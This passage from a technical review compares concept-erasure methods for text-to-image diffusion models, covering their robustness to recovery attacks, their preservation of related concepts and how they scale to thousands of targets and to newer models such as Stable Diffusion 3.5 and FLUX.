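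In the TICoE team's own tests, two prompt attacks succeeded 2% and 4% of the time after TICoE erased "gun". The same attacks succeeded 20% and 47% of the time against ESD, and 36% and 8% against UCE. The 2% may be partly luck, because the first attack succeeded 12% of the time when the team used 20 descriptions and 20% when they used 40.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, go further and specify what each picture should become. They pair a picture containing the target with an edited copy that lacks it, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic version of the same scene. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the original and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the clean latent of the copy, the model should predict the noise

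$$\epsilon^*=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

because subtracting that noise leads to the copy. VisualErase trains this prediction both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. SPEED takes care to leave the empty prompt alone, but here the point is to stop the model from drawing the target without any text. A retention loss keeps the model's predictions for the edited copies unchanged.

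The team compared several methods of erasing Van Gogh's style. The prompt column gives the result of the most successful of five prompt attacks. STEREO is another method that trains against adversarial inputs.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompt attack | Embedding attack | No text | Everyday FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% | 14.5 |
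| MACE | 4% | 56% | 26% | 72% | 12.4 |
| RECE | 18% | 64% | 40% | 72% | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

Without text, most of the edited models produced Van Gogh's style almost as often as the original did. Some of the people who created VisualErase also designed this text-free test, so a result from another team would be useful.

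When Xiang and colleagues let VisualErase change only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the text-free test still recovered the erased concept 46% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they trained all the attention layers. UCE, SPEED and MACE edit only some or all of these key and value matrices, so they probably can't prevent this kind of recovery, however well one chooses the replacement or the protected set.

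VisualErase took 14 minutes of training on an H100 to erase Van Gogh, about half as long as STEREO. Someone also has to make and check the pairs. The team used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh and 50 for Taylor Swift.

### Do neighbours pay for robustness?

Several papers describe a trade-off between resisting recovery and preserving other concepts. In tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues on ten objects and three styles, an embedding attack succeeded less than 7% of the time against three methods, but a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52% to 60% of those methods' pictures. Against the other four methods, the attack succeeded 32% to 71% of the time, and the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 70% to 75% of pictures. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) likewise finds that STEREO and another robust method, DUO, resist attacks better than its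 own method but preserve other concepts much less well.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of robustness, because the methods also differ in other ways. One of the three robust methods only trains the model to make the target less likely and does nothing to protect other concepts. Among the four less robust methods, greater robustness didn't always come with a large loss on other concepts. ESD-u cut the attack's success rate to 32%, from 66% for ESD-x, and lost only one point on unrelated concepts.

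Experiments that change one part of a method are more informative. Adversarial training alone harmed other content in both Receler and AdvUnlearn, slightly in one and severely in the other. Adding a term to protect that content repaired most or all of the harm. In VisualErase, the retention loss lowered the everyday FID from 22.0 to 14.7 while the text-free attack's success rate stayed at zero. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from leaving out such a term.

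But everyday captions are a poor test of whether related concepts stay intact. In EraseBench, Receler and AdvUnlearn damaged similar artists more than any other method, though they damaged similar objects only about as much as MACE and ESD. AdvUnlearn may have damaged artists because its retain set uses prompts for ordinary objects, which do little to protect an artist such as Cézanne. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) also attributes much of the trade-off to fixed lists of what to erase and what to keep.

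TICoE offers the best evidence that a robust edit can spare closely related concepts. After it erased "gun", cameras remained recognisable in 92.1% of pictures, compared with 92.5% for the original model, 87.3% for UCE and 68.3% for ESD. After it erased "tench", goldfish remained recognisable in 96.3%, compared with 59.6% for UCE. Training on pictures doesn't guarantee this, since Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also does so, left cameras recognisable in only 39.7%.

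TICoE's scores cover six neighbours that its own team chose. VisualErase reports scores only for everyday captions. All the attack rates above come from models with a single erased concept, so they are not enough to infer what trade-offs robustness would require when erasing a hundred.

### Reading the result

If a prompt recovers the target concept, the model still holds it, provided the detector is right. But detectors disagree widely about nudity. Using the same prompt attack on ESD, Gong and colleagues measured 66% success and Zhang, Chen and colleagues 73%, but Xiang and colleagues only 5.6%. Xiang and colleagues had found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so they used a vision-language model to detect recognisable explicit nudity instead. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be ranked against each other.

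Tests that give a model more than a text prompt need a control, because the test itself may reintroduce the concept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the technique behind their embedding attack was designed to teach models new objects. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues had edited models finish pictures that the original model had begun, and STEREO's failure rate rose from 3% to 21% when the original model generated more of each picture. Running the same test on a model that never learned the target concept would show how much of the recovery comes from the test.

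Passing a recovery test is weaker evidence than failing one. All six attacks that used prompts or embeddings failed to recover Taylor Swift from the model edited with STEREO, but the text-free test had a 94% success rate. Small samples also limit what a pass can show. The Van Gogh test had zero recoveries in 50 attempts, which is still compatible with a true recovery rate of about 6%. A useful report of a pass therefore gives the attacker's level of access, the attacks, the detector and the number of attempts for each target.

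## Extending the edit to thousands of concepts and newer models

The longest erase lists that left a model working had about a hundred targets, but a film studio could easily ask for thousands. A single matrix can't handle that many in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because the text embeddings it acts on have only 768 dimensions. With 2,000 targets, the matrix's outputs for over 1,200 of them are determined by its outputs for the rest.

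Training time also becomes a problem. In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate that training for about 2,000 targets would take 81 hours with MACE and 242 hours with CPE. MACE already performs worse as its list approaches 100 names. CPE attaches a small nonlinear module for each target and generates pictures more slowly as the list grows. The paper's method, ETC, uses one nonlinear network for all the targets and needs no list of protected concepts.

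### A concept as a cloud of embeddings

A name's embedding changes with the sentence around it, which is one reason why edits that protect a single vector per concept are imperfect. ETC inserts each name into 2,582 sentences and records the embedding of the name's last token each time. It compresses the resulting cloud of points to 32 dimensions and describes it with a mixture of four Student's t distributions:

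$$P_c(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\pi_i\,t(z\mid\mu_i,\Sigma_i,\nu)$$

Each component has a weight $\pi_i$, a centre $\mu_i$ and a shape $\Sigma_i$. The degrees of freedom $\nu$, which ETC sets to 2, control how quickly the probability falls with distance from the centre. In one dimension, this distribution has 3.8% of its probability more than five units from the centre, compared with less than a millionth for a standard bell curve.

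These heavy tails matter because ETC uses the edge of the cloud to set where the erasure should stop. It draws training examples of the target from the region holding the most likely 80% or 90% of the cloud, and it draws anchors, which the edit should leave unchanged, from outside that region. If the anchors still look like the target, training preserves part of the target concept instead of erasing it.

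Seo and colleagues illustrate this with Emma Watson. Unlikely points from a Gaussian mixture still produced her face, while those from the t mixture produced weaker likenesses. When they erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Gaussian mixture left 8.96% of targets recognisable and the t mixture left 0.24%. Accuracy on other celebrities was almost the same (89.5% and 89.4%). But a t mixture with eight degrees of freedom, which is much closer to a Gaussian, left only 0.72% recognisable, so the tails may not explain the whole difference.

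Gaussian mixtures can still be useful for other purposes. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) fits a mixture to prompts about a single broad concept and uses its components to identify which variant of the concept a prompt refers to.

### Moving the cloud to an unfamiliar face

ETC replaces each target with a blend of three other concepts. For Chris Evans, these are Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. ETC first picks the concept most similar to the target among those whose cosine similarity to it is at most 0.3, then adds the two concepts most similar to the one it picked.

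It then calculates an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the whole cloud but can't split it:

$$T(z)=Az+b,\qquad (A,b)=\arg\min_{A,b}\ W_2\big(T(P_{\text{target}}),\,P_{\text{blend}}\big)$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points must move to turn one cloud into another. (The full version also converts between the two clouds' coordinate systems.)

An unrestricted map would split the target's cloud into three parts and send each to a different actor. If the three actors are narrow clusters at $-3$, $0$ and $3$, and the target is a bell curve of width one, the best affine map stretches the curve by about 2.2, so most of it falls between or beyond the clusters. In the example pictures, the affine map produces an unfamiliar face, while the unrestricted map produces one of the three actors.

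The argument for using three replacements depends on those pictures, because a single replacement scored as well on erasure and slightly better on preservation. With ten replacements, 3.92% of the targets remained recognisable. Running the celebrity detector on the new faces would show whether any of the three actors is still identifiable.

### One network for the whole list

A network called MoEraser applies these maps. It adds a correction $m(f)$ to each text embedding $f$ before the linear layer $W$ that receives it. Training minimises

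$$\|W(f_t+m(f_t))-Wf_{\text{map}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|W(f_a+m(f_a))-Wf_a\|^2$$

where $f_t$ is a point from the target's cloud, $f_{\text{map}}$ is its new position and $f_a$ is an anchor. The structure is the same as UCE's objective, but $m$ is nonlinear. It can correct a small region of embedding space and do almost nothing elsewhere, so the limit of 768 no longer applies.

MoEraser is a mixture of experts, with several small networks and a router that chooses which to use for each embedding. The version for 2,072 concepts has 16 experts, uses 12 at a time and adds 7.6% to the model's parameters. In the test with 50 celebrities, a linear layer of similar size left 7.89% of targets recognisable, one ordinary gated network left 0.48% and the mixture left 0.24%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the gated nonlinearity, although the mixture may matter more for longer lists of concepts.

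The anchors also include random noise. Training with noise alone kept 88.1% of the other celebrities recognisable, and adding points from the edges of the clouds raised this to 89.4%. So a network that changes only small regions seems to need far less explicit protection than a matrix does.

### Making the model depend on the network

Anyone with the weights could delete an added module. To discourage this, ETC damages the layer that follows it:

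$$W_{\text{damaged}}=W+\alpha\,e\,p^{\top}$$

The columns of $p$ are the main directions of the target embeddings, $e$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the damage. ETC then trains MoEraser further until it and the damaged layer together give the same outputs as before.

When Seo and colleagues removed MoEraser from the model with 50 erased celebrities, the detector recognised only 7.2% of the people the model should have kept, compared with 89.4% with the module in place. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 30.87 to 23.36. For the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, they offer only pictures as evidence that the damage makes the module necessary.

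Besides deleting MoEraser, an attacker could try to reconstruct the original layer. For embeddings far from any target, MoEraser and the damaged layer together imitate the original layer. The attacker could record their combined outputs for a few thousand random embeddings and fit a new matrix to them by least squares. That matrix should approximate the original layer, including its response to the targets. The removal test doesn't cover this attack.

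ETC is also vulnerable to prompts designed to bring back erased content. An attack that used the model's weights to find such prompts succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 67% for MACE and 30% for CPE, which trains against such attacks. Adding CPE's adversarial training to ETC lowered the rate to 29% but increased the time erasure took from 0.35 to 3.3 hours. These figures apparently come from models edited to remove explicit content, so they don't show how well an edit with thousands of targets resists such attacks.

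### The test with 2,072 concepts

For the main test, Seo and colleagues erased 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used another 325 celebrities, 430 styles and 279 characters to measure how well the edit preserved other concepts.

Because styles and characters lack reliable detectors, 203 people each compared 40 pictures with the original model's versions and judged whether the concept was still there and whether the quality had held up. Each cell below gives the percentage of "yes" answers about presence, first for erased concepts and then for concepts to be kept. SAFREE is a generation-time method that projects prompt embeddings away from unwanted directions.

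| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20 / 28 | 25 / 24 | 21 / 14 |
| SPEED | 22 / 22 | 14 / 19 | 10 / 13 |
| MACE | 40 / 47 | 31 / 32 | 16 / 16 |
| SAFREE | 88 / 90 | 83 / 87 | 85 / 84 |
| CPE | 16 / 54 | 22 / 60 | 12 / 43 |
| ETC | 10 / 69 | 13 / 72 | 13 / 72 |

With UCE, SPEED and MACE, people found erased concepts in the pictures about as often as kept ones, so these methods no longer separate the two groups. Only the two nonlinear methods, CPE and ETC, still do. Each number is based on roughly 225 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but ETC leads CPE by 12 to 29 points on kept concepts.

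Seo and colleagues write that ETC matches or exceeds SAFREE on the concepts to be kept. This is broadly true of picture quality, but ETC scores 12 to 21 points lower on whether those concepts survive. SAFREE changes so little that its scores of 84% to 90% are probably close to the highest an edit could get. ETC therefore still damages a noticeable share of the concepts it should keep.

A vision-language model detected the kept concepts more often in the same pictures, finding them in 87% to 96% of ETC's. By its results, ETC again had the best balance between erasing and preserving.

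Unlike the usual celebrity test, this test measures damage to concepts that nobody specifically protected. ETC trains without named protected concepts, and the people, styles and characters to be kept weren't used as replacements either. The scores don't separately show damage to the concepts most similar to the erased ones, however.

The edit hardly changed everyday pictures. Their CLIP score went from 31.34 to 31.28 and their FID from 14.04 to 13.96. MACE's CLIP score in the same setting was 18.24. ETC took 5.6 hours to prepare the clouds and 2.8 hours to train on one A6000 GPU.

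ETC's advantage is much smaller for short lists. After erasing 50 celebrities, it kept 89.4% of the others recognisable, compared with 88.3% for CPE and 84.6% for MACE.

### Why edits for Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't carry over

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens in the same attention operation. If $x$ marks the image and $c$ the text, each layer calculates

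$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_x;Q_c]\,[K_x;K_c]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_x;V_c]$$

where the semicolons stack the two sets of tokens. The text tokens now have queries of their own, so they gather information from the image as well as supplying it. By the second layer, the vector for "Gogh" depends on the half-finished picture, the starting noise and the timestep. UCE and SPEED need to know in advance which embedding each matrix will receive, and in these models that is true only near the input.

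Stable Diffusion 3.5 also encodes text with two CLIP encoders and a language model called T5, while FLUX uses one CLIP encoder and T5. An edit fitted to one encoder's embeddings can leave the name intact in another's. T5 also processes text in both directions, so the embeddings of words before a name carry information about it too. This conflicts with MACE's cleaning step, which relies on those embeddings being the same with or without the name.

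A third difference, which is easier to handle, is that these models learn to predict a velocity, the direction between image and noise, instead of the noise itself. Training objectives can usually be rewritten in terms of velocity. *GEM* (2026), for example, builds on training a model so that its velocity prediction for an unsafe prompt matches a frozen copy's prediction for a harmless one. Concept Ablation does much the same with noise. The new models are also vulnerable to recovery attacks. *BEM* (2026) cites ReFlux, an attack that reactivates erased concepts in FLUX.

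Infinity, an autoregressive model, predicts an image bit by bit, from coarse to fine scales, so erasure methods that train on noise predictions don't apply. But closed-form edits suit it because its text embeddings stay fixed and enter through cross-attention at every layer.

Erasure methods can get around joint attention by acting on the text before it reaches the first transformer layer. The double-projection method did this on FLUX, and ETC does it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. In a second study, with 515 erased concepts and 153 participants, people still found the erased concept in 12% to 28% of ETC's pictures and the kept concepts in 69% to 74%. SPEED left erased and kept concepts about equally recognisable, and participants judged its picture quality to be preserved in at most 43% of answers. This comparison did not include UCE, MACE or CPE.

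### UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* makes a broader comparison, though with far fewer targets. It tests a new method, BLOCK, alongside UCE and LocoEdit, a closed-form method that edits only the layers most relevant to a concept. The evaluation used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to judge pictures covering ten styles and a set of everyday objects. LLaVA's judgments matched those of two human raters on 84 of the 89 pictures on which the raters agreed.

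The table gives the percentage of pictures in which LLaVA still found the target, first for erased styles and then for erased objects. The paper instead reports the share in which LLaVA did not find it.

| Model | Before editing | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62 / 94 | 59 / 62 | 38 / 16 | 30 / 32 |
| FLUX | 32 / 95 | 34 / 64 | 33 / 13 | 11 / 7 |
| Infinity-2B | 39 / 96 | 19 / 14 | 31 / 28 | 13 / 9 |
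| Infinity-8B | 63 / 96 | 20 / 11 | 23 / 25 | 15 / 10 |

UCE and LocoEdit seem to have removed no styles from FLUX. UCE's reported success rate with styles is 67%, but LLaVA already failed to find the requested style in 68% of the unedited model's pictures.

LocoEdit works much better on Infinity, where the text stays fixed, than on the two joint-attention models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The researchers had to adapt its method of finding relevant layers for those two, which may have weakened it. UCE, by contrast, removed objects more fully from the joint-attention models than from Infinity. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it left the erased object recognisable in half as many pictures as BLOCK did, but it did more damage to other objects, which remained recognisable in 82% of pictures, compared with 93% for BLOCK. On Infinity, other objects remained recognisable in only 69% of pictures after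 UCE.

BLOCK replaces the layer between the text encoder and the image generator with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate that layer using a large set of separate features. For each input $x$, only the 32 most active features contribute:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature $z_i$ adds a multiple of its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the output. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that its name activates and pairs each one with a feature $j$ that the empty token activates. It then replaces the target feature's column:

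$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\ \leftarrow\ \frac{z_j^{\varnothing}}{z_i^{\text{target}}}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}$$

The target's activation cancels the denominator, so its name now produces nearly the same output as the empty token. Neighbouring concepts keep their outputs unless they share features with the target.

Training the transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes 101 minutes, after which each new target takes under a second. But the method depends on the transcoder's training data. When the researchers trained it on five styles and erased five others, LLaVA still detected the erased styles in 47% of pictures. A company that can't predict which concepts it will have to erase would therefore need much broader training data than the 20 objects and ten styles used here.

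The paper also removes up to ten concepts together. Its charts show BLOCK's combined score declining gradually while UCE's and LocoEdit's drop sharply, especially when they remove concepts one after another. Ten concepts are too few to predict what would happen with hundreds.

### Two erased concepts in one picture

Nearly all tests of multi-concept erasure prompt for only one erased concept per image, even when the edit erased a hundred. This made some sense for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which struggles to draw several characters together. FLUX can put SpongeBob, Mario and a wolf in one scene, so a test prompt can now include several erased concepts at once.

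*MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) built a benchmark of about 28,000 such prompts from ten characters and ten objects. It used a language model to write the prompts and kept only those for which FLUX drew every requested concept in all three trial pictures.

Their method, Mosaic, trains an adapter for each target but doesn't merge them. During generation, it runs the original model and each edited version separately and compares their velocities at every patch of the image:

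$$D^{(i)}=\big\|v^{\text{base}}-v^{(i)}\big\|_2$$

The difference is largest where target $i$ would appear. To check this, Ko and colleagues compared the maps with outlines from a segmentation tool and found high overlap in the early and middle steps. Mosaic uses each edited model's velocity in that model's region and the original model's velocity everywhere else, so erasing Mario shouldn't disturb the tree behind him.

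In the table, scene preservation measures how well the rest of the prompt still appears. EraseAnything is an earlier method for flow models.

| Prompt | Method | Erasure success | Scene preservation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | MACE | 29% | 81% | 137 |
| Two characters | EraseAnything | 4% | 93% | 150 |
| Two characters | Mosaic | 55% | 93% | 117 |
| Character and object | MACE | 21% | 82% | 98 |
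| Character and object | EraseAnything | 3% | 93% | 106 |
| Character and object | Mosaic | 34% | 92% | 93 |

Mosaic is clearly the best of the three, but it still fails on almost half of the two-character prompts and two thirds of the mixed ones. If success requires both targets to disappear, its 55% success rate on two-character prompts is about what a method that removes each character 74% of the time would achieve. Thirteen people also rated Mosaic highest for removing the targets. For prompts with three targets, the paper mainly shows example pictures, and it doesn't test styles.

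The result for MACE may partly reflect the difficulty of transferring it to FLUX. Ko and colleagues fitted every layer to embeddings taken from the input, but joint attention has already changed the text vectors by the time they reach the deeper layers. A version that fits each layer to the vectors it receives might do better.

Mosaic also needs an extra pass through the model for every target it checks. With two targets it takes about 2.5 times the usual computation, even though it blends velocities only in the first three quarters of the steps. Checking a hundred targets this way would be impractical, so a service would first have to detect which ones a prompt contains. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) avoids the extra passes by training one adapter to imitate several single-concept erasers, and the original model for everyday prompts. It introduces the everyday prompts gradually, because including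 them from the start tends to favour preservation over erasure.
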